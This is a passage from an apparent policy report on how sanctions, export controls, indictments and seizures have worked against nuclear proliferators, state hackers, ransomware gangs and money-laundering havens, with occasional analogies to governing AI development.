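Fear of invasion could explain when Qaddafi gave up the programme, but not the talks, which had begun in 1999. The seizure of the ship also left him with little hope of continuing in secret. Libya had bought a great deal of equipment but got little of it to work, so he gave up less than it might seem. Macdonald lists Libya among the failures of American pressure, which is fair for the two decades before 2003. Sanctions probably made a settlement attractive at the end, but nobody can show that sanctions alone would have produced one.

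North Korea had almost nothing to lose in its dealings with the United States. In 1994, after a crisis in which the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor site, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. This Agreed Framework froze the plutonium programme for eight years, as Miller notes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019).

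North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium during the freeze. Miller says this broke the spirit of the deal, but also that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

The UN then imposed sanctions that by 2017 banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests anyway. China accounts for the vast majority of the country's trade and could do far more damage than the United States, but it has never wanted to risk the collapse of the North Korean government. An attack was always dangerous too, because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery.

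### Iran

Iran was also largely outside the American economy, and unilateral American sanctions had little effect on its nuclear work for most of two decades. An exiled opposition group exposed the secret programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). UN sanctions followed from 2006. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved.

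In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and intrusive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Broad sanctions were a major reason Iran agreed, since it had rejected similar limits when it faced less pressure. But Iranian voters had also elected a president who promised to end the country's isolation, and the countries negotiating with Iran had dropped their demand that it stop enriching altogether.

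The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to the limits at first, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that Iran accumulated highly enriched uranium from 2021. Iran therefore showed restraint under economic pressure before 2015 but expanded its programme under the same kind of pressure after 2018, when it had less reason to believe that restraint would bring relief.

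Military attacks since then have made the effect of sanctions very hard to isolate. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States attacked three of the sites on 22 June, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July and agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September.

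Later that month the UN sanctions returned through the 2015 deal's "snapback" procedure, which let any remaining party restore them without facing a veto. According to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the European powers acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or clarified the state of its uranium. The sanctions freeze assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Russia and China refuse to recognise their return.

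Iran met none of the European conditions. It stopped applying the Cairo procedures after the sanctions returned. It formally cancelled them in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about its uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Snapback had probably lost most of its force as a threat by then. Iran had lived under the harshest American sanctions for seven years and had just been bombed, so snapback could add little further harm.

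Talks in early 2026 covered enrichment, missiles and Iran's support for armed groups, according to CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*. A third round ended without a deal on 26 February, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran days later. The fighting eased in April, but no nuclear limits had emerged by November.

Sanctions did not keep Iran from building the enrichment equipment that military strikes destroyed in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025) described the difference in the programme before and after the strikes as night and day.

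It also ended the inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), in November 2026 the agency could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The second war did little to resolve this uncertainty. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) found the agency's assessment largely unchanged after three months.

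### The Khan network

Individuals and companies also took part in this trade. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that served the European enrichment company Urenco. He took designs for its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan and built the country's programme with parts from European companies. Many of those sales were legal, because export control lists covered complete centrifuges and special parts but left out much ordinary industrial equipment. When Britain blocked the sale of devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors, Pakistani buyers tried to buy the components instead.

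In 1983 a Dutch court tried Khan in his absence, convicted him of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. By then he was a powerful man in Pakistan, which would not have handed him over to serve a sentence.

From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They split the Libyan order among a factory in Malaysia, a trading company in Dubai and engineers in Switzerland and South Africa. This exploited gaps in the law. The Malaysian authorities concluded that the factory had committed no offence there, and Malaysia did not adopt a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

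American and British intelligence officers uncovered the network, and the ship they had stopped on its way to Libya gave them evidence they could show to other governments. The prosecutions came later and led to light punishments for the participants.

| Participant | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan, head of the network | Pakistan | Confessed on television and received a pardon in 2004; under house arrest until 2009; never tried for the sales |
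| B. S. A. Tahir, who ran the Dubai business | Malaysia | Detained without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Germany | Five and a half years in 2008, but he went free because of time already spent in custody |
| Gerhard Wisser, engineer | South Africa | 18 years in 2007, all suspended, with three years of house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges, engineer | South Africa | 13 years in 2008, all suspended |
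| Urs and Marco Tinner, engineers | Switzerland | 50 and 41 months in 2012, which they had already served before trial |

Prosecutors had trouble building cases. The Tinners had helped the CIA, and in 2007 the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence in their case, saying it included designs for nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, witnesses and documents were scattered across countries that did not want to share them. The United States put sanctions on 13 people and three companies in January 2009, five years after Khan's confession and long after the business had closed.

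A few years in custody at worst, after about 15 years of profitable sales, is a weak deterrent to anyone considering the same trade. Exposure did more than punishment, because the partners could no longer ship anything without being watched. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required every state to adopt controls on nuclear exports, which made it harder to set up the next factory in a country without such controls.

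### Delay or abandonment

Export controls have slowed programmes more often than they have ended them. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years to produce a bomb, while those begun later took about 17. Only three of the ten later programmes had succeeded. The change roughly coincides with the tightening of supply.

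Hymans mainly blames bad management by leaders who interfered with their scientists. Macdonald cites Hymans's view that the exporters' group had a limited effect before the 1990s, and Sarkar says that the United States struggled throughout the 1970s and 1980s to stop allied firms from selling equipment with both civilian and military uses. Controls can't explain all ten years of extra delay, but they probably explain some of it, since a programme that has to buy parts through front companies will get some bad ones and wait a long time for others.

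Pakistan shows how a government can get around a successful denial. The loss of the French plant set back its plutonium work by many years, but Khan's centrifuge programme was already under way and gave it highly enriched uranium for a bomb instead. Libya, by contrast, found a willing supplier for almost everything but lacked the engineers to make the equipment work.

Bombing also delays a programme, but it may make the target more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret enrichment programme that lasted until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. *The Right Tool* (2021) argues that researchers should weigh the risk that such measures backfire as well as their chance of success.

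A delay has lasting value only if the government's reasons for wanting a bomb change before the delay ends. Those reasons did change in South Korea and Taiwan, partly because both kept American support after stopping their programmes. Countries on bad terms with the United States fared worse. Miller points out in his CNAS article that Iraq dismantled its programme but remained under sanctions until the United States invaded in 2003, and that NATO helped to overthrow Qaddafi eight years after he gave up Libya's. Iran limited its programme in 2015, and the United States reimposed sanctions three years later.

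Miller thinks these episodes have undermined the assurance that a government can escape punishment by complying. In November 2026, the United States demanded written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, refused to send the uranium abroad and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later.

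## Do indictments and personal sanctions deter hackers who cannot be arrested?

Charges and personal sanctions have seldom made a government stop hacking, and they have not stopped criminal hackers whose governments tolerate them. They have made it harder for the hackers to travel and sometimes to get paid. Police operations that seized servers and money did more immediate damage, though most of the groups came back or their members joined other groups.

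Most of A. Q. Khan's partners lived in countries that were willing to prosecute them, but a Chinese army hacker or a Russian ransomware developer lives in a country that won't hand him over. Any charge against him therefore has to deter without an arrest. Engineers on an AI project in an uncooperative state would be in a similar position.

### What a charge can do without an arrest

A hacker charged by the United States risks arrest when travelling abroad, even years later, because the country has extradition treaties with more than 100 others. Maurer and Hinck (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, expect this to matter most to contractors and criminals who do occasional work for a government, because they can decide that the work isn't worth the risk. Serving officers have much less choice about the work they do.

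Charges also expose people whose work depends on secrecy. In 2018 the American, British and Dutch governments named several officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The investigative group Bellingcat used the names to find vehicle registrations for 305 apparent GRU operatives, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020).

An indictment is also a more credible accusation than a press statement because it has to rest on evidence fit for a court. Allies can cite it when they join the condemnation. The charging government can use it as leverage in negotiations or as grounds for sanctions and export controls.

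Export controls that accompany an indictment can do more harm than the charge. In 2018, American prosecutors accused the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of stealing chip designs, and in the same week the Commerce Department cut off its American supplies. Production largely stopped within months, years before a federal judge acquitted the company in 2024.

Indictments also carry a risk for prosecutors, who may have to reveal sensitive evidence in court. When they first charged Chinese officers, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that anyone could prove the charges in court without revealing a lot about American spying on China. A Russian company charged over interference in the 2016 election later exploited a similar problem. It hired American lawyers to contest the case, which entitled it to request the prosecution's evidence while its owner stayed in Russia. The Justice Department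 dropped the charges against the company and a sister company in 2020. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, treat this retreat as a new obstacle for the whole policy.

### The five Chinese officers

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa, to steal commercial secrets. The United States had never before charged foreign military hackers. No country has arrested any of the five.

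A month later Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers choose which files about American military aircraft to steal. The arrest got little publicity, but Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took it more seriously than the charges against the officers.

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. About a week before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would put significant strain on relations if the dispute was not resolved. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The commitment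 had no enforcement mechanism and did not cover ordinary spying.

The best data on what happened next come from the security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 suspected Chinese groups and their intrusions into organisations in the United States and 25 other countries. Most of the monthly figures below come from Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), and the July 2015 figure comes from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

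| Month | Active intrusions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 55 | |
| April 2014 | 72 | |
| May 2014 | 57 | The United States charges the five officers |
| June 2014 | 54 | Canada arrests Su Bin |
| July 2015 | 40 | |
| September 2015 | 10 | Obama threatens sanctions; the two presidents announce their commitment |
| May 2016 | 3 | |

Nguyen credits the charges with the decline, because the count had been rising and began to fall in the month that prosecutors announced them. The data can't support such precise timing. Dark Reading gives a total of 262 intrusions over more than three years, but the monthly counts from December 2013 to June 2014 alone add up to 415, so FireEye must have counted an intrusion again in every month it remained active. A lower count could therefore mean that victims had expelled their intruders or that fewer new break-ins had occurred. The charges also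 came on 19 May, late in the month, and that month's drop only returned the count to its level of the previous winter.

The steepest fall came more than a year later. The count dropped by 14 in the thirteen months from June 2014 to July 2015, and by 30 in the next two. FireEye also placed the most dramatic drop in the summer before the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. By then the United States was openly threatening sanctions, and Xi had a state visit to protect. The threat of sanctions fits the timing better than the charges, although the charges had shown that the United States could identify the hackers and was willing to embarrass China over them.

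### Why the intrusions fell and then returned

FireEye suspected several causes, including Chinese military reform, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, are much more sceptical about the effect of American pressure. They think the hackers learned to hide better, and that Xi's campaign against corruption stopped officials from stealing secrets on the side.

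The dates fit the reform explanation only loosely. Xi began his anti-corruption campaign around the start of 2013, well before intrusions fell. The main reorganisation of the PLA's cyber units came on 31 December 2015, three months after the count reached 10. But officers may have become more careful once they saw that change was coming, though outsiders cannot observe whether they did.

Better concealment is harder to rule out. Nguyen cites a senior technologist at another security company, CrowdStrike, who also saw a decline and noted that Chinese hackers were still using familiar methods against important government targets. Nguyen reasons that the hackers would have used better methods on those targets if they had them. This is a fair point about the groups CrowdStrike could see, but a group that had successfully changed its methods would not appear in anyone's count.

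Some of the hacking may also have moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers reported that Chinese theft of trade secrets was increasing again, and some attributed the increase to this shift. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the ministry, alleging a twelve-year campaign that had reached many companies by hacking the firms that ran their computer systems. The United States accused China of breaking the 2015 commitment, and twelve allies issued statements of their own.

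CrowdStrike's 2019 report *Huge Fan of Your Work* examined a long campaign against Western makers of aircraft parts, which it linked to China's effort to build its own airliner. By then the United States had arrested a malware developer connected with the campaign and had a Chinese intelligence officer extradited. CrowdStrike still concluded that the benefits to China of the theft seemed to have outweighed the consequences.

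China probably reduced commercial theft by its army for about two years under the threat of sanctions, and then did more of it through another agency. By then the threat had become less believable. Goldsmith and Williams point out that more than three years after Obama's order, the United States had not used it against China for commercial theft. In December 2018 the Treasury Secretary reportedly blocked a proposal to do so because he feared it would harm the trade talks. Hacking was also easy to resume, because China had kept its hackers and their tools. A government that suspended AI training but kept its chips and engineers could start again just as easily.

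### What the systematic studies measured

John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division when it brought the first cases, has defended charges as part of a package with sanctions, trade measures and diplomacy. Maurer and Hinck also defend charges, but they don't think charges put enough pressure on a government to stop it hacking. They value charges more for disrupting hacking, especially where charges divide a government from its hired hackers.

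Hinck and Maurer reviewed 24 American cases, unsealed between 2014 and 2019, against 93 foreigners suspected of hacking or running online influence campaigns for a state. They considered what each case might have achieved, given relations with the country concerned. This method suits a study of diplomacy, but it does not compare hacking before and after the charges. They suggest thinking of the policy like the policing of organised crime, where constant effort reduces the criminals' gains without ending the crime.

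*Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* (Machtiger, 2022) used a narrower sample, limited to indictments that explicitly attributed the hacking to a state. The article gives their number as fourteen in some places and fifteen in others. Machtiger alone sorted them by the hackers' status, the operation's aim, the target and the crimes charged, and nobody checked his sorting. Prosecutors had charged soldiers more often than intelligence officers, but he found no clear rule about whom they charged or for what.

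Because of that inconsistency, he recommends charging hired hackers, and charging state employees only when an operation falls outside what states legitimately do and harms private Americans. A government could then at least tell from an indictment what it was supposed to stop doing, whereas now it might reasonably conclude that prosecutors charge whatever they can prove.

Nguyen makes the strongest claim that charges deter hackers without an arrest. She compares cases from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and infers each hacker's motive from his behaviour. She theorises that public criminal charges deter hackers who seek status, for themselves or their country, by shaming them. In her theory, charges also tend to deter thrill-seekers, but not hackers who want money.

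North Korea fits the last part of the theory well. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over the Sony and WannaCry attacks, but North Korean hackers kept stealing. The FBI says they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

The SamSam case is less convincing. In November 2018 prosecutors charged two Iranians with extorting ransoms from American hospitals and cities, and the attacks stopped at once. Nguyen classifies the two as thrill-seekers, although prosecutors alleged they had collected about $6 million. If extortionists count as thrill-seekers when they stop and profit-seekers when they carry on, no case could disprove the theory. The Treasury also sanctioned two other Iranians over the scheme and published their bitcoin addresses, so the charges alone may not explain why the attacks stopped.

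Nguyen argues that the threat of sanctions deters, and that imposing them too early leaves the target with nothing more to fear. The Chinese case supports her, since China made its commitment while sanctions were still only a threat. But the case also shows the limit of the tactic, because a government can't keep threatening for years without acting.

### How many are arrested

By 2019, only about six of the 93 people in Hinck and Maurer's sample (6%) had been arrested. They name five: Su Bin; an Iranian caught in Turkey; a member of a Syrian hacking group caught in Germany; a Chinese malware developer caught in Los Angeles; and Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire in Canada who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts. All five were outsiders rather than serving officers, and had worked with, for or in support of a state.

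The proportion has probably fallen since then. The United States charged 25 more Chinese and Russian suspects, including intelligence officers and contractors, in March 2024, September 2024 and March 2025. It had none of them in custody when it announced the charges.

Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. There were about 15 indictments, so roughly one operation in ten led to charges, or somewhat more because some indictments covered several operations. If 6% of those charged are arrested, the chance of arrest is around 0.6%. This estimate is very rough because it combines a rate for operations with a rate for people. At those odds, a penalty that depended on arrest would have to be well over 100 times the gain to deter anyone.

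Some of these hackers are still arrested, usually because they travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Milan's Malpensa airport, where he had arrived on holiday with his wife. American prosecutors allege that, on the orders of China's Ministry of State Security, he hacked universities in 2020 to get their COVID-19 research and later hacked email servers around the world. He denied the charges and fought extradition.

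Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole payment-card data, was the son of a member of parliament. In 2014 he went on holiday to the Maldives, where the authorities handed him to American agents even though the country had no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2017 an American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

A government can shorten its hackers' sentences if it holds prisoners whom other countries want back. Seleznev served about ten years before going home in August 2024 in a large prisoner exchange between Russia and Western countries. That November, the United States returned Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, in a swap with China. As part of a deal in 2016, Obama pardoned the Iranian caught in Turkey.

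A state can also keep its people at home. CrowdStrike reported in 2019 that Chinese security researchers were barred from conferences and hacking competitions abroad after the arrest in Los Angeles. Such a ban protects them from arrest but cuts them off from foreign colleagues. A similar ban would hurt AI researchers, who also exchange a lot of ideas at conferences.

Even a hacker caught in the act may go free. In April 2018, Dutch officers detained four Russians with hacking equipment next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The four had diplomatic passports and the United States had no charges ready, so the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. American prosecutors charged them that October.

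### Ransomware gangs and their suppliers

Criminal groups need paying customers, which makes them easier to hurt than an army unit. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. In many gangs, a core team writes the software and runs the website, while hackers called affiliates break into companies and share the ransom with the core team.

In December 2019 the United States charged two leaders of the Russian gang Evil Corp and sanctioned the group. Its alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, stayed in Russia. The sanctions worked mainly by making victims afraid to pay, because Americans who paid the gang could now be breaking the law. Some of the firms that negotiate ransoms also refused to deal with the gang.

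Evil Corp responded by disguising its ransomware under a series of new names. By 2022, the security company Mandiant had found hackers linked to the group using software from LockBit, a much larger franchise. A victim who paid LockBit could not tell that some of the money was going to Evil Corp. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) reported in 2024 that the sanctions had seriously disrupted the group and damaged trust among its members. The agency also identified Yakubets's deputy as a LockBit affiliate who had tried to extort at least $100 million.

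In February 2024 police from several countries seized 34 servers belonging to the ransomware gang LockBit, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and took decryption keys that victims could use. Affiliates who logged in found a message telling them that the police had their details. The gang had a new website running within a week. In May the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the man they believe to be its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, and the United States charged him.

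On the day it named Khoroshev, the NCA announced that LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 before the February operation to 69. His exposure can't explain a fall that had already happened. The seizure and the affiliates' fear that the police knew who they were probably explain most of it, though the United States had also charged and sanctioned two affiliates in February. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The sanctions on Khoroshev may have contributed to that later fall, because they made paying LockBit legally risky. LockBit survived and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

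Seizures have also worked without arrests. In 2014 prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, the first Russian in Hinck and Maurer's sample, as police in several countries took over the network of infected computers he allegedly ran. The operation broke up the network, but Bogachev stayed free in Russia. In 2022 the FBI spent about seven months inside the systems of the Hive ransomware gang and quietly gave its victims decryption keys, sparing them some $130 million in ransom demands. It then seized the gang's servers.

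The effects of sanctions and seizure are easier to compare for the exchange Garantex, because the seizure came almost three years after the sanctions. Garantex operated mainly from Moscow and converted cryptocurrency, including ransom payments, into ordinary money. It kept trading after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. American prosecutors say it handled at least $96 billion between 2019 and 2025, much of it after the sanctions.

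In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's website and servers, and Tether, which issues a dollar-linked token, froze about $28 million in Garantex's accounts. Garantex suspended its services at once. Days later Indian police arrested Aleksej Besciokov, one of its alleged administrators, while he was on holiday in Kerala.

Garantex soon reappeared as a new exchange called Grinex. The US Treasury says Garantex employees created Grinex and moved customers' money there, and that Grinex handled billions of dollars within months. The Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. The seizure stopped Garantex after three years of sanctions had failed to, but its customers were without an exchange for only a short time.

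Hosting firms have also tried to evade sanctions. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware gangs. In November the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company that it said Aeza had used to move its operations out of reach. Authorities do better when they can get at the servers themselves. Dutch police took 127 servers offline in February 2025, a day after the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, the Russian hosting firm that used them.

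Chainalysis estimates that victims worldwide paid about $1.25 billion in ransoms in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Police pressure probably contributed to the fall, as did victims' growing refusal to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for victims, says that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups would explain some of that change, as would gangs' poor record of keeping promises to delete stolen data. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half in 2025, so they were still attacking but earning less from each attack.

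### What Russia did about the gangs

In 2021, after ransomware attacks shut the Colonial fuel pipeline and disrupted the meat producer JBS, President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against gangs on Russian territory. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses at the request of the United States and broken up the gang REvil. It identified 14 members. An American official said one of the people arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack.

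Nguyen thinks Russia made the arrests to recover the status it lost when the United States charged its hackers. Russia also had a more immediate reason to offer the United States something, because it was massing troops around Ukraine and demanding concessions from NATO. It invaded six weeks after the arrests, and cooperation on cybercrime then collapsed.

Eight of the REvil suspects were convicted, four in 2024 and four in 2025, on charges involving malware and stolen payment-card data. The first four received sentences of four and a half to six years. The other four received five years, but the court released them for time already served. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate of the same gang, was arrested in 2021 as he crossed into Poland, and an American court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months.

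Russia has acted against a few others. In October 2024, days after the United States sanctioned the exchange Cryptex and an associated payments dealer, Russian investigators announced they had detained almost 100 people connected with these businesses. A month later Russian prosecutors took Mikhail Matveev to court for writing ransomware, the year after the United States charged and sanctioned him.

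These cases show that Russia can act against cybercriminals when it wants to. It tried its suspects at home because its constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. It is not known to have acted against Yakubets or Khoroshev. According to the NCA, Yakubets's father-in-law, a former security service officer, used his connections to protect Evil Corp from the Russian authorities after the 2019 sanctions. The agency also says that Russian intelligence had earlier assigned the gang to hack targets in NATO countries.

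## What made host states act against illicit business on their soil?

Foreign pressure has made some governments act against illicit business that they profited from or tolerated. Dozens of countries passed laws against terrorist financing after being put on a public list by an international body. Switzerland stopped hiding foreigners' bank accounts from their tax authorities after the United States prosecuted its banks. Cambodia arrested its most prominent alleged scam boss and raided hundreds of sites under pressure from the United States and China. Most governments in this position have more to lose than Russia, which risks little by tolerating ransomware gangs because it is already under heavy Western sanctions.

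Pressure on host states worked best where foreigners could check the result, such as the text of a law or an account balance. Some of the business moved to places under less pressure.

### How the money-laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards on how governments should fight money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and most other countries have promised, through regional bodies, to follow its standards, though these have no legal force. About once a decade, foreign experts visit each country and rate both its laws and how well they work in practice. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it improves too little, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees an action plan with it. The country leaves the list by completing the plan and passing an inspection visit.

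FATF's separate blacklist for the worst cases consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country through banks, without forbidding trade. Regulators can fine banks for failing to check their customers. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on the lists, put these fines at close to $2 billion for 2021. Banks must look harder at risky customers, but the rules don't define exactly who is risky, so banks use the list as a simple guide by country. They delay payments, charge more, and sometimes stop dealing with a listed country's banks. The listed country's banks then press their government to do what FATF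 wants. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied for reform.

Morse estimates that countries listed by FATF were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to pass a strong law against terrorist financing. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had such a law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Within five years of listing, almost all of the listed countries had one, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of adopting one over the same period.

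This result is partly built into the process, because a country without the law usually has to pass it to get off the list. But the listed countries had been the slowest to act, and it is hard to explain without the list why they overtook unlisted ones such as Germany and Brazil.

### How much listing costs

Researchers disagree much more about the economic damage. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country. They measured both inflows and GDP by the quarter, so one quarter's loss would equal about 1.9% of a year's output. In a simpler analysis of the same data, inflows dropped sharply at listing and then recovered.

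Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used similar methods and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF estimate. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

The damage from being listed could be smaller still. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) concluded that listing led banks to move resources away from listed countries. But its estimate of a roughly 15% fall in bank inflows rested on only ten listed countries, because data were missing for the others. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) questions whether banks punish listed countries at all. When the sample includes all 47 listed countries, the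 effect shrinks to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Banks can also buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may not need FATF's opinion of a whole country.

The threat can work even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, because governments respond to the loss they expect, and many finance ministries evidently expect a large one. But a threat that rests on a mistaken belief is fragile, since if a few countries ignored the list without harm, others could follow.

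### Whether anyone enforced the new laws

A government can easily pass a law it doesn't intend to enforce. A 2022 FATF review found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were applying them effectively. The poorest countries do worst. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These countries are also over-represented on the grey list. More than half of those listed in early 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), and many of them have a greater shortage of investigators than of laws.

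For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules by emailing thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that pressure on the havens had changed business practice there as well as the law.

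FATF now asks for more evidence of enforcement. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the grey list and had to increase its investigations and prosecutions before FATF removed it in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Critics still think FATF removes some countries too easily. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog’s blind spot* (2024) criticized FATF for removing Turkey despite concerns about its support for Hamas.

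Nobody knows whether the lists have reduced money laundering itself because, according to Morse, there is no good data on it. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and they fall after a country passes a comprehensive law, but she points out that a worried government may be taking many other measures at the same time.

### How Switzerland gave up bank secrecy

A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for a banker to reveal a client's affairs. Switzerland also treated simple tax evasion as an administrative matter, so it usually refused to help foreign tax authorities pursue evaders. For decades Switzerland lost nothing by refusing, and its banks earned fees on the evaders' money.

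In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, began telling American investigators how the bank helped Americans hide money. In February 2009 UBS admitted helping clients evade tax, paid $780 million and, with the Swiss regulator's approval, handed over the names of about 250 of them. The next day the United States sued for information on 52,000 accounts. The two governments settled in August for information on about 4,450 of them. A Swiss court blocked the deal in January 2010, and parliament got around the ruling by approving the deal in June.

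Switzerland gave way because it could not risk losing UBS. The bank's balance sheet was more than three times the country's GDP, the state had rescued it only months earlier, and a criminal conviction in the United States could have led the bank to lose its licence to operate there. Charges against individuals mattered less. American prosecutors charged Raoul Weil, one of UBS's top executives, in 2008, but Italian police did not arrest him until 2013, and a Florida jury acquitted him the following year.

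Wegelin, founded in 1741, was the oldest bank in Switzerland. It took in American clients who were leaving UBS, and its managers thought they were safe because the bank had no branches outside Switzerland. But it needed an account at another bank to make payments in dollars, and it held one with UBS in Connecticut. In February 2012 the United States indicted Wegelin and seized more than $16 million from that account. By then Wegelin had sold most of its business to another Swiss bank. It pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. In all, it paid about $74 million for helping Americans hide more than $1.2 billion.

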